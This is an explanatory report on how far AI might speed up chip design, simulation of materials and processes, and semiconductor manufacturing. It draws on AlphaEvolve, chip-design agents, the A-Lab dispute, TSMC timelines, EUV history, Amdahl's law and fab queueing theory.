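The published figures are mostly for software. AlphaEvolve sped up one important operation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%. This cut total training time by only 1%, which implies that the operation had taken about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve sped up another common operation by up to 32.5%. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made two operations used for calculating on encrypted data run about 1.3 and 1.2 times as fast on an existing TPU.

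Improvements like these belong more to the software loop than to the speed-up loop. Each program also has a limited amount of waste to remove, and engineers have already removed much of it from the most heavily used programs.

### Knowledge that companies keep to themselves

Language models learned programming from vast amounts of public code, but chip designers publish much less of their work. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview of AI in chip design, argues that data and reusable circuit designs are the main barriers to entry, because most real designs stay inside the companies that made them. A start-up that sells its own chips has particular trouble getting such data, since chip companies see it as a competitor.

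Verkor's agents made mistakes that fit this explanation. The statements in an ordinary program run one after another, while the parts of a circuit all work at once. One agent wrongly reasoned that a circuit would be faster if fewer lines of its code depended on one another. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too much software and too little hardware. The agents corrected such errors once they saw the timing reports, but lost time doing so. A company like Google, with years of its own designs to train on, should have less of this problem.

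The companies that sell design software have another advantage, because engineers already rely on their programs to simulate and check chips. In 2026 the three largest sellers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all offered AI agents, largely built on Nvidia's software. Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026) describes Cadence's agent as a "fully autonomous virtual engineer". Synopsys has seven specialised agents and planned to make them generally available by the end of the year, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) points out that the companies mean different things by "autonomous". All the agents still depend on conventional software to calculate whether the circuits they propose will work.

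Ricursive Intelligence is the company most openly trying to build the loop in which AI designs better chips, which then train better AI. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded it in 2025. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* describes its pitch as cutting chip design from years to weeks. By January 2026 it had raised $335 million and was worth $4 billion, with fewer than ten employees. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* announces a general version of the language model behind its design platform, which scored 80.52 on a test of programming by AI agents. The score shows that the company can train a strong model for its size, but not yet how good the model's chips would be.

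### Cheaper, sooner or better

AI could reduce the engineering work needed to design a chip, finish the design sooner, or make the chip better. Reports of progress often don't distinguish between these benefits. Only a better chip lets the next digital researchers think faster. Finishing a design sooner shortens the time between chip generations, and less engineering work per chip lets a company attempt more designs.

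The savings in labour have the most support. Google says AlphaEvolve reduced some programming jobs from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, and that in two days it found better rules for managing fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The possible savings on whole chips are large. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the cost of designing a 5-nanometre chip at $450–500 million, with human labour making up roughly 50–70% of design costs. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the design would still cost 30–50% as much as before. (Sequoia is an investor in Ricursive and has an interest in a large market.)

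The most striking example of a shortened schedule is Jalapeño, a chip by OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom. Huxiu reports that it reached tape-out in about nine months, compared with the usual 18 to 24. This was a real commercial project, but it's unclear how much of the time saved was due to AI, since an experienced partner with proven circuits to reuse can also save a lot of time. Krishna and colleagues forecast that teams with AI agents will tape out even the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. That would be a sixfold improvement, but it is only a forecast, and it comes from a company that sells the agents.

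The evidence for better chips is the thinnest. Chips with AlphaChip's shorter wires have been manufactured, but the measured gain is a few percent. Verkor's adding circuit ran at 896 million cycles a second on an FPGA, faster than a comparable commercial circuit of about the same size, but it is one small part of a processor. Frostbite's gains would matter far more if they held up in manufactured chips and in tests against stronger competitors.

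### How much of the path this covers

AI agents have produced working results in architecture, logic design, verification and layout. The clearest cases of AI work inside manufactured chips are in logic design and layout. AI has produced far fewer results in process development and equipment. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a chip manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography (the printing of circuit patterns on silicon) several times as fast, which lets the company simulate larger areas. Faster simulations could help engineers improve a process, but the engineers still have to show that it works on real silicon.

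This gap matters because transistor density depends on the manufacturing process. Suppose a new process arrives every two years, and designing a chip for it takes another two. If AI cut the design time to two weeks, each chip would come out almost two years sooner, but new chips would still arrive two years apart. This one-time gain would be smaller if designers started work before the process was ready, as they often do.

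Better architecture could add to the progress from each new manufacturing process, and AI may find improvements that people have missed. But for computer speed to keep doubling at shorter and shorter intervals, AI would have to either keep finding such improvements with the same transistors or speed up process development as well. The public record of AI in chip research contains plenty of evidence on how quickly agents can design a circuit, but almost none on how quickly they could develop a new way to make one.

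## Replacing physical experiments with simulation

People can try out an idea in their heads before acting on it, while natural selection can test a new trait only by producing animals that have it. Vinge (1993) wrote that running such "what if's" lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expected that machines running simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

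The speed-up loop needs simulations of the manufacturing process that can replace physical experiments, so that faster computers shorten the experiments as well as the thinking. Simulation already lets chip makers avoid many experiments, but it is reliable only for some questions. In studies that measured how much better choices of experiments reduce the number needed, the reduction was a factor of two to four, far short of a thousand.

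### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly explains why he doubts that faster thought would speed up progress very much. Thinkism is his name for the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem will solve it. He argues that thought alone can't show how cells age, because that takes a great many experiments, and living cells can't be hurried. He also argues that without a particle collider, physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new. Kelly anticipated the reply that an AI could simulate the experiments. A simulated cell might run far faster than a real one, but researchers would have to check it against real cells, which would take calendar time.

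They would not have to recheck the model each time they used it, though, just as nobody retests the laws of optics before designing a lens. A well-tested model can replace any number of experiments, as long as it still works on cases that differ from the ones people tested. Much of the disagreement about simulation in chip research is over whether models work on such cases.

Kelly's examples are also harder cases than chips, because ageing takes decades while etching a wafer takes minutes. He was arguing against the claim that a superhuman AI would transform technology within days of appearing, though he hoped AI would speed up discovery significantly. His argument is therefore much stronger against a takeoff in days than against one in years.

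### What a simulation needs

Researchers can rely on a simulation if they know the laws involved, can finish the calculation in a reasonable time, and have checked the results against reality. Simulation can't replace Kelly's collider, because physicists build colliders to find out what the laws are. Chips are better suited to simulation. The equations of quantum mechanics, which describe how electrons and atoms behave, are about a century old, and nobody expects a new transistor to violate them.

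The calculation is the hard part because electrons repel one another. The behaviour of each electron therefore depends on all the others, and the work grows steeply with the size of the system. *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) lists how much computation the main methods typically need. The most popular, density functional theory, uses the overall density of the electrons instead of their full joint behaviour. Coupled cluster theory describes how electrons avoid one another in pairs and threes. Full configuration interaction includes every possible arrangement of the electrons among a set of orbitals, which are functions that describe where electrons can be.

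| Method | Cost for a system of size N | What 1,000 times more computing buys |
|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory | N³ | A system 10 times larger |
| Coupled cluster, the usual "gold standard" version | N⁷ | A system 2.7 times larger |
| Full configuration interaction | about 4^N | About five more orbitals |

After all ten doublings in the earlier examples, researchers could apply the gold-standard method to molecules less than three times as large as before. Shortcuts can improve on these figures, and for large systems, the computation required by some versions of density functional theory grows only in proportion to the system's size.

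Researchers can't always rely on the faster method. *Coupled Cluster con MōLe* (2026) describes density functional theory as often too inaccurate for quantitative predictions, while coupled cluster, the gold-standard method, usually comes within about 1 kilocalorie per mole of experiments. Small errors in energy matter because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the atoms have to cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about five, and an error of 3 makes it wrong by a factor of more than 150.

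Simulating motion is demanding in a different way because each step depends on the last. A simulation of moving atoms typically advances about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step, so one second of real time takes about 10¹⁵ steps. At 1,000 steps per second, that would take over 30,000 years. With more processors, engineers could simulate a larger piece of material, but the steps would still have to run in order, so serial speed matters here as it does for a digital mind. Even with computers 1,000 times as fast, one second would take about 32 years. For most manufacturing processes, engineers therefore use coarser models that leave out individual atoms, and they adjust these models to fit measurements.

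Quantum computers might eventually help, mostly with small systems. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that quantum computers will become cheaper than classical ones for full configuration interaction in about 2032 and for gold-standard coupled cluster in about 2036, if the computation required by the quantum method grows as N³. On that assumption, they would never become cheaper than classical computers running density functional theory, which already scales as N³.

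### Letting neural networks predict the answer

Researchers can avoid much of this computation with machine learning. They run the demanding calculation on many small examples, train a neural network to reproduce the results, and then use the network for new cases. For example, *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (2025) describes a simulation of liquid water based on coupled cluster results. The calculations for the training data took 1.6 million processor-hours, although less strict settings could reduce that to about 63,000.

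Neural networks have greatly improved simulations of small molecules. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and Vogels, 2025) trained a network to supply the part of density functional theory that physicists have to approximate. Its error on a standard set of chemistry problems was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than that of the best method in a slower class. *Coupled-cluster molecular properties across the main group that extrapolate beyond training size* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the error in energy to 0.23, compared with 13.2 for a common form of density functional theory. Its network adds only about a tenth of a second to one ordinary calculation. The network learned from molecules of at most 24 atoms, yet it predicted to within about 1% how easily an electric field distorts a 44-atom chain.

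This greatly reduces the extra computing time needed for higher accuracy, but not yet for the materials in a chip. The network of He and colleagues covers nine elements in small, electrically neutral molecules, whereas a transistor contains crystals, metals and deliberately added impurities. For larger systems of this kind, most networks are trained on density functional theory calculations instead, so they reproduce that theory's errors and add their own.

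*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested six such networks against laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Two completed every simulation, and two others failed on more than 85%. Even the best had density errors above the 2–3% that is acceptable in practice. The networks' errors were typically two to three times as large for minerals in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. One of the two networks that completed every simulation had errors of more than 80% in the minerals' stiffness. Good results early in a simulation did little to predict whether it would fail later.

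Estimating the network's uncertainty may not help either. One common method moves the atoms slightly and measures how much the prediction changes. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between the size of this change and whether the network it tested was wrong about a material.

Fast researchers could lose especially large amounts of subjective time to unnoticed errors. A team that thinks 1,000 times as fast as people and trusts a faulty model for one calendar month wastes more than 80 subjective years. It would do better to spend some of that time looking for faults, and AI can already help. In *MLIP Detective*, Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) built agents that guess where a network might fail, test the guess with simulations that need little compute, and send the most suspicious cases to human experts. The agents found that one network assigned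 too much energy to some molecules containing oxygen or fluorine when they sat on a surface. Standard benchmarks can miss such faults. This one could matter for chipmaking, since manufacturers commonly etch silicon dioxide with gases that contain fluorine.

### Transistors, light and plasma

Lithography is well suited to simulation because the laws of optics are simple and thoroughly tested. The main limit is computing power, so Substrate could simulate larger areas after AlphaEvolve made its software faster.

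Transistors are harder to simulate, but simulations of them have improved quickly. Ziogas, Ben-Nun and colleagues reorganized how an existing program moved its data (*A Data-Centric Approach to Extreme-Scale Ab initio Dissipative Quantum Transport Simulations*, 2019). On the same number of processors, the program could then simulate a device of more than 10,000 atoms in a fourteenth of the time it had needed for 1,000 atoms. A more realistic calculation, which includes how electrons affect one another as current flows, had reached only about 3,000 atoms by 2024 (*Electron-Electron Interactions in Device Simulation via Non-equilibrium Green's Functions*).

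Fourteen months later, *Acceleration of Atomistic NEGF* (2026) reported the same kind of calculation for a silicon ribbon 52 nanometres long, with 25,344 atoms, on the supercomputer Frontier. The standard algorithm works along the ribbon in order, so the researchers had to find a way to parallelize it. Simulating the ribbon as part of a working transistor still required too much computing, because the calculation must be repeated until the electrons and the electric field they create are consistent. Smaller transistors would be easier to simulate. One that is 0.7 times as large in every direction has about a third as many atoms, so if the computing required grows as the cube of the number of atoms, it would need only about a twenty-fifth as much.

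Etching is even harder to simulate. In plasma etching, electrically charged gas removes material from the wafer, and some of its particles hit the surface with hundreds of electron-volts of energy, pushing atoms much closer together than they are in an ordinary crystal. *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) tested simulations of this process on silicon dioxide. An existing network called 7net-0 had fairly small average errors in mild etching simulations, but those averages did not reveal a serious error at short distances. When two atoms came closer than about 0.8 ångströms, the network predicted that their energy would suddenly drop below zero, when they should have repelled each other strongly.

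Practical etching simulators use coarser models with adjustable parameters that engineers set using data from real wafers. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) attempts this with only a few microscope images of wafers in cross-section. Other groups train networks to predict the result of an etch directly. *EPreNet* reports that one such network predicted how far the etched shapes would deviate from the intended ones with an average error below 15%. That is accurate enough to rule out bad recipes, but probably not to choose the final one.

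### Engineers against algorithms

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at Lam Research, an etching equipment maker, measured how far good judgement can reduce the number of experiments. They turned process development into a game in which players tried to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. A player chose a recipe of pressure, temperature, gas flows and power, and a simulator returned measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the equipment. The player who met the target at the lowest cost won. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

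Six process engineers with doctorates took part. To make the same progress, those with more than seven years' experience spent about half as much as those with less than one, and the best of them met the target for $105,000. Three algorithms, working without help, each built a statistical model from the results so far and used it to choose the next recipe. Only 13 of their 300 attempts beat the best engineer. One attempt that the researchers let run to the end cost $739,000.

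Engineers and algorithms worked much better together. Engineers improved their recipes quickly at first but struggled with the final adjustments, which the algorithms did well despite wasting experiments early on. The median cost fell to $52,000 when the best engineer started the work and the best algorithm finished it. Handing over too early usually made the total higher than the engineer's cost alone, and handing over too late meant the engineer had already paid for many poor experiments.

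Thinking was free in this game, so the results show how much money better decisions can save. Experienced players spent roughly half as much as inexperienced ones, and the algorithm halved the cost again. A fourfold saving is valuable to a chip maker, but experiments would need a far larger one to keep up with researchers who think 1,000 times as fast.

The saving in calendar time may also be smaller than the saving in money, because the algorithms tested one recipe at a time, while engineers tested an average of four at a time. With $30,000, an engineer can test 24 recipes in six batches of four, while an algorithm can test only 15 and has to wait for the laboratory after each one.

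Current AI models should play better than these algorithms, which began with no knowledge of etching, because a model that has read the research literature would not have to explore blindly. Kanarik and colleagues expected that giving computers more background knowledge would let them take over earlier. But they thought the shortage of data would persist, because small interactions between the settings become important near the target, and engineers need new measurements there for every process. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* makes a similar point about each new stack of materials on a wafer.

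The game took place entirely in a simulator, but it isn't evidence that simulation can replace experiments on wafers. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the summary of a talk about the study, describes the simulator as "not precisely predictive". If it had been, Lam could have had a computer try millions of recipes and then etched one wafer to confirm the best one. Engineers in real laboratories still test about a hundred recipes for a process, at over $1,000 each.

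### The A-Lab dispute

Researchers can now predict new materials far faster than anyone can make them. Google DeepMind alone announced 2.2 million predicted crystals in 2023. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., *Nature*, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley built to help synthesis catch up. The researchers selected compounds that calculations showed to be stable or nearly stable. AI models trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other models identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 17 days the laboratory tried 353 recipes, and the researchers originally claimed to have made 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

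Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The calculations had assumed that every element has its own fixed places in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same places at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered versions. Leeman and colleagues thought this explained about two-thirds of the claimed successes. They also found the automated analysis of X-ray patterns unreliable.

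The A-Lab team partly conceded in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, January 2026), explaining that they had meant "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. They had checked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 results and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, so the corrected total is 36 of 57. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still repeats the claim of 41 new compounds.

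The corrected result is still a success for robotics, but it is weak evidence that AI can discover materials without people to check its conclusions. The failures also support Kelly's argument. Eleven of the 17 targets that the laboratory failed to make involved slow reactions. The robots heated each sample for only four hours. When the researchers ground up the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more compounds formed. With faster thinking, the researchers might have tried this sooner, but the powders would still have reacted at the same speed.

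### How often predicted materials form

In November 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues) reported a stricter test, an attempt to make 34 compounds that large public databases listed as stable or close to it. Only eight formed the predicted structure or another ordered one, and three of these were completely new compounds. Ten targets produced disordered versions of the predicted structure, and eleven separated into several substances.

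Success rates vary widely between projects. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted, all from a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of its 15. The databases also disagree on 14 of the 31 targets that appear in more than one, with one database listing the target as stable and another as unstable.

Better predictions could have avoided most of the failures. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that 11 of their targets met three conditions: the main database listed them as stable, a simulation showed that small vibrations would not make their structures fall apart, and a separate model gave less than a 20% chance of disorder. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. A few calculations that take little compute would have cut the number of experiments from 34 to 11 without losing any successes. However, the researchers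 found these conditions using the same 34 results, so the conditions may not work as well on new compounds.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Other automated laboratories, often called self-driving laboratories, have become faster and more varied. One system in the February 2026 review can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day. *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* (Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle, 2025) describes MINERVA, which makes, purifies and measures seven materials without human help.

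*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes work closer to chip manufacturing. The laboratory grows thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, and adjusts the temperature, power and two gas flows to reduce disorder in the film. The researchers extracted a simple rule from its results. A person who followed the rule without machine learning nearly matched the laboratory's best film after 58 attempts. Such knowledge carries over to the next project, where it could also reduce the number of experiments.

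*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that automation has not yet considerably raised the rate of discovery, and that predictions of new materials still outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude. This is partly because published recipes often omit important details. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether they are reporting a design, a material they have made, a property they have measured or a claim they have confirmed, a distinction that mattered in the A-Lab dispute.

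Robots mostly let a laboratory run more experiments at once without shortening each one, so they help the speed-up loop as extra researchers would. Most self-driving laboratories also handle only a few manufacturing steps, while making a chip takes hundreds.

### What still needs real chips

Simulation has largely replaced physical tests for some of the questions in chip research and has barely affected others.

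| Question | What simulation can do now | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does a circuit compute the right answers? | Mostly settle it | The rules are exact, if engineers have a trusted reference |
| What pattern of light will reach the wafer? | Mostly settle it | The laws of optics are simple and well tested |
| How well will a new transistor design work? | Narrow the options | The most realistic calculations are still too expensive |
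| Which recipe will etch the right shape? | Narrow the options | Models need adjusting to real wafers |
| Will a predicted material form? | Narrow the options | Disorder and slow reactions often interfere |
| How many defects will a new process leave? | Very little | Many causes are specific to the equipment or unknown |
| What share of the chips will work? | Very little | The failures that matter are extremely rare |
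| Will the chip still work in ten years? | Very little | The process is far too slow to follow atom by atom |

The share of chips that work is called the yield. Suppose a chip has ten billion transistors and needs all of them. If a manufacturing process produces one faulty transistor in ten billion, about 37% of the chips will work. If it produces one in a hundred billion, about 90% will. A simulation of one perfect transistor can't distinguish between these two processes, even if it is accurate to a fraction of a percent. Engineers can calculate the yield once they know the rate and type of defects, but they learn these by making wafers and examining them. The defects may come from a worn machine part or a trace of contamination that nobody thought to include in the model.

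Wear is hard to simulate because it happens slowly. The simulations in Mannan and colleagues' test covered 50 trillionths of a second, and ten years is about six billion billion times as long. Engineers can age physical chips faster by running them at high temperatures and voltages, so Kelly's claim that testing has to match the pace of its target is too strong even for wear. But they still have to infer how long the chip would last in normal use, which requires knowing how it fails, and a new material may fail in a way that nobody has seen.

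Defects and wear are also the main obstacles to designing several doublings ahead, which cut the time from seven years to four and a half in the earlier example with a six-month floor. Researchers would have to predict the behaviour of materials and processes that differ greatly from any they had tested, and the networks in these studies tend to do worst on cases unlike their training data. Smaller steps keep the simulation closer to known results, so the seven-year path is more realistic for now. The faster path would become more likely if networks like the one for small molecules worked equally well on surfaces and crystals, but researchers would still have to learn about defects from real wafers.

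## How long it takes to make a new chip

Nobody can run a mind on a new chip until a factory has made it. A new design for an existing manufacturing process now takes two to three years to reach customers in quantity. A new process takes five to seven years, a new fab takes three to five, and the newest kind of machine for printing circuits took about 35 years. Thinking takes up most of the time in designing a chip but very little of the time in building a fab, so faster researchers would shorten chip design far more than fab construction.

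*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software partly because better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years. That is fair for new manufacturing processes and fabs, but too pessimistic for new chip designs.

### From design to finished computer

Design takes the longest, usually 18 to 24 months to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. The factory then makes the masks and starts processing wafers, the thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Machines coat a wafer with a film, shine light through a mask to print a pattern on it, etch away part of the film and clean the surface, then repeat this for each layer. The trade association ECIA says manufacturing takes 12 weeks on average and more than six months for the most complex chips. Final assembly and testing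 can add four to eight weeks, as workers and machines cut up the wafer, mount each chip in a package that connects it to the rest of the computer, and test it.

The designers therefore get their first samples, known as first silicon, about four or five months after tape-out. If these reveal a fault that requires new masks, very fast researchers might correct the design in an afternoon but still have to wait three months or more to see whether the correction worked.

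Volume production requires another pass through the fab, with thousands of wafers. If testing the samples takes a month or two and the first production run takes four or five months, a new design reaches customers in quantity 27 to 36 months after work on it began. Design takes up about two-thirds of that time.

Shortages can make the wait longer. C.C. Wei is the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. According to a TSMC statement on SemiWiki, customers start discussions with the company at least two to three years before production. Finished chips also need a building, racks and electricity before they can be used, and Wei said TSMC checks the progress of its customers'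 data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage.

### A new manufacturing process

TSMC's next major process, A14, will replace its current "2-nanometre" process. (These names no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.) Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop such a process, build the capacity for it and raise production to high volume. By July 2026, A14 test circuits had reached close to 90% of the intended transistor performance, and close to 90% of the test memories worked. Even so, TSMC plans to begin trial production only in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Much of the remaining work is finding out why the other memories fail, which engineers do by processing more wafers.

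New processes arrive more often than every five years because their development overlaps. TSMC began volume production at 3 nanometres in late 2022 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025, and A14 should follow about three years later. This overlap weakens the speed-up loop, because engineers are about halfway through developing the next process by the time chips from the current one are available, and the faster chips can help only with the remaining work.

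New processes also improve chips less than they used to. TSMC expects its A14 process to make chips 10–15% faster at the same power, or to use 25–30% less power at the same speed, and to fit close to 20% more circuitry in the same area. If circuit speed rose 12.5% every three years, it would take nearly 18 years to double. Computers improve faster than this because designers also specialize circuits, build larger chips and connect them more closely.

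### Fabs in Arizona and Taiwan

Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. TSMC's first Arizona fab roughly fits this. The company announced it in 2020, and Focus Taiwan reports that commercial production began in the last quarter of 2024. The fab was still raising its output in July 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The building for the second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, and volume production there should begin well over a year later, in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, a report on TSMC's October call.

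TSMC's plans in Taiwan look much quicker. In April 2026 the company announced an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2027, 9 to 14 months later. In October it announced another there, with production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. The first fab in Arizona took more than four years from announcement to production. The comparison favours Taiwan, because TSMC may have started construction there before the announcements, and Arizona was a new site for it. But the gap is large enough to suggest that experienced builders and nearby suppliers save a lot of time. TSMC also puts its newest processes in Taiwan first, because production there has to be closely coordinated with research and development.

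The company can sometimes add capacity without building a new factory. In Tainan, it is converting machines that made 5-nanometre chips to make 3-nanometre ones. This adds 3-nanometre capacity sooner than building would, but leaves less capacity for 5-nanometre chips.

### Thirty-five years to a new kind of machine

Chip makers print the finest patterns on today's chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, because light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while chip makers in the mid-1980s used wavelengths of 436 and later 365 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

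In 1984, Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese company NTT, began to consider using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to make chips. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) recounts that the audience seemed unwilling to believe his first results when he presented them in 1986. *EUV Lithography* gives the resolution of that first demonstration as 4 micrometres, which was coarse even then. By 1990, researchers at AT&T had printed features of 50 nanometres. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale 29 years later, in 2019.

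| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Kinoshita presents the first EUV images |
| 1990 | AT&T prints 50-nanometre features |
| 1997 | ASML starts its EUV programme |
| 2006 | ASML ships its first prototypes to research centres |
| 2010 | A pre-production machine starts up at Samsung |
| 2013 | ASML ships the first production machine |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with EUV-made chips |

Some of the delay came from low demand and limited resources more than from physics. US government reviewers rejected an early proposal partly because they thought nobody would ever need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. In 2001 ASML assigned a small group with modest resources to build a prototype. The industry also started decades before it needed the technology, because older light sources still worked well. Faster researchers with more money could presumably have saved many of these years.

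The engineering was also very hard. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, and turns them into plasma. Engineers needed 250 watts of light to print 125 wafers an hour, and took years to reach that power. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an account on ASML's site, quotes Jos Benschop, who started the company's EUV programme, admitting that he once forecast volume production for 2006, which was 13 years too early.

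The nine years after 2010 matter most for the speed-up loop, because a customer already had a working machine. ASML still had to make it productive enough to be affordable, and chip makers needed one or two generations of their own processes to learn to use it. They had to improve the masks, light-sensitive coatings and design software together, and results from each affected the others.

The next version of the machine, High-NA EUV, has also arrived later than planned. In 2022 ASML expected customers to use it in volume production in 2025. 张 reports that TSMC now intends to adopt it in 2030, because Wei expects it to be mature and affordable by then. Wei was answering an analyst who thought TSMC was behind its competitors, so the timing is at least partly a business decision.

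Even a proven machine is slow to copy. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML reportedly makes only 15% of it in-house. When ASML wanted to go from 40 machines a year to about 60 in 2022, Hofman reports, its main difficulty was getting suppliers to expand.

### Three loops through hardware

The speed-up loop can run through new designs, new processes or new fabs, and each has its own generation time.

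| Loop | What improves | Time for one generation now | Where most of the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New designs on an existing process | The circuits on the chip | 2¼ to 3 years | Design |
| New processes in existing fabs | The transistors and wiring | 5 to 7 years, with a new process about every 3 | Experiments on wafers |
| New fabs | The number of chips | 3 to 5 years | Construction, installing machines and raising output |

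A process that depends on a new kind of machine would take much longer than the table suggests. Forethought points out that fabs can often start making a new design immediately, while ASML's improvements have to wait for new machines to be built and installed. It expects AI to automate the quicker work first and then help shorten the slower work. This seems likely, but the quicker work would first have to produce enough progress on its own to make that possible, using only existing types of transistors.

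The six-month floor in the earlier example of ten doublings is roughly the time it takes to manufacture a chip with a new design once the thinking is done. It would be far too low for a new manufacturing process.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. Let p be the share of the original time that goes on the part that speeds up, and let s be how many times as fast that part becomes. Then

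speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new time as a fraction of the old, which is the part that stays the same plus what remains of the part that got faster.

Suppose a chip generation takes 36 months, half of it thinking and half physical work, and the thinking becomes 100 times as fast. The thinking then takes about five days, but the physical work still takes 18 months. The generation now takes about 18.2 months, a speed-up of 1.98 times. Making the thinking a million times as fast would save only about five more days, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original time spent thinking. In this case the limit is 2.

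Thinking takes up about two-thirds of the time needed for a new design, so the same hundredfold increase in thinking speed would make the work 2.9 times as fast, cutting it from 36 months to about 12. If thinking took up only a tenth of the time needed to build a fab and bring it to full output, that work would be 1.1 times as fast. Faster thinking alone would therefore help new designs the most and barely affect new fabs.

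With an 18-month floor, the ten doublings would take 15.5 years. The first would take two years and the other nine a year and a half each. The total would be seven years with a six-month floor and 20 with no acceleration.

The example's weakness is its assumption that the physical half stays at 18 months. Researchers would live through 150 subjective years during that half, and they would surely spend some of them trying to shorten it.

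### Most of the time in a fab is waiting

A wafer spends most of its time in the fab standing in front of machines, as EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, explains. The reason is the same as for queues at a shop. Machines are expensive, so fabs keep them busy, and work then piles up whenever a machine breaks down or several batches arrive together. INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* notes that manufacturers have long used queueing theory to understand this. Its standard result for one machine with randomly timed arrivals, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, is

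average wait = t × u/(1 − u) × (1 + v)/2

Here t is the average processing time, u is the share of time the machine is busy, and v measures how much processing times vary (it is 0 if they are all the same). With v = 1, wafers at a machine that is busy 90% of the time wait nine times the average processing time. If the machine is busy only half the time, they wait as long as the average processing time. Reducing the machine's load in this way cuts the total time there from 10t to 2t and requires no new science.

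A real fab is more complicated, because wafers return to the same machines again and again and the company makes many products at once. INFICON therefore studied whether the theory holds in a working fab. Still, the formula shows that a fab with spare machines can make chips much faster. Spare machines are expensive, though. Going from 90% busy to 50% busy means nearly twice as many machines for the same output, and an EUV machine reportedly cost $350 million in 2023. In *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, Yinug says that raising a fab's output when demand rises is harder than flipping a switch. The formula explains why, since using the last few per cent of capacity adds the longest queues.

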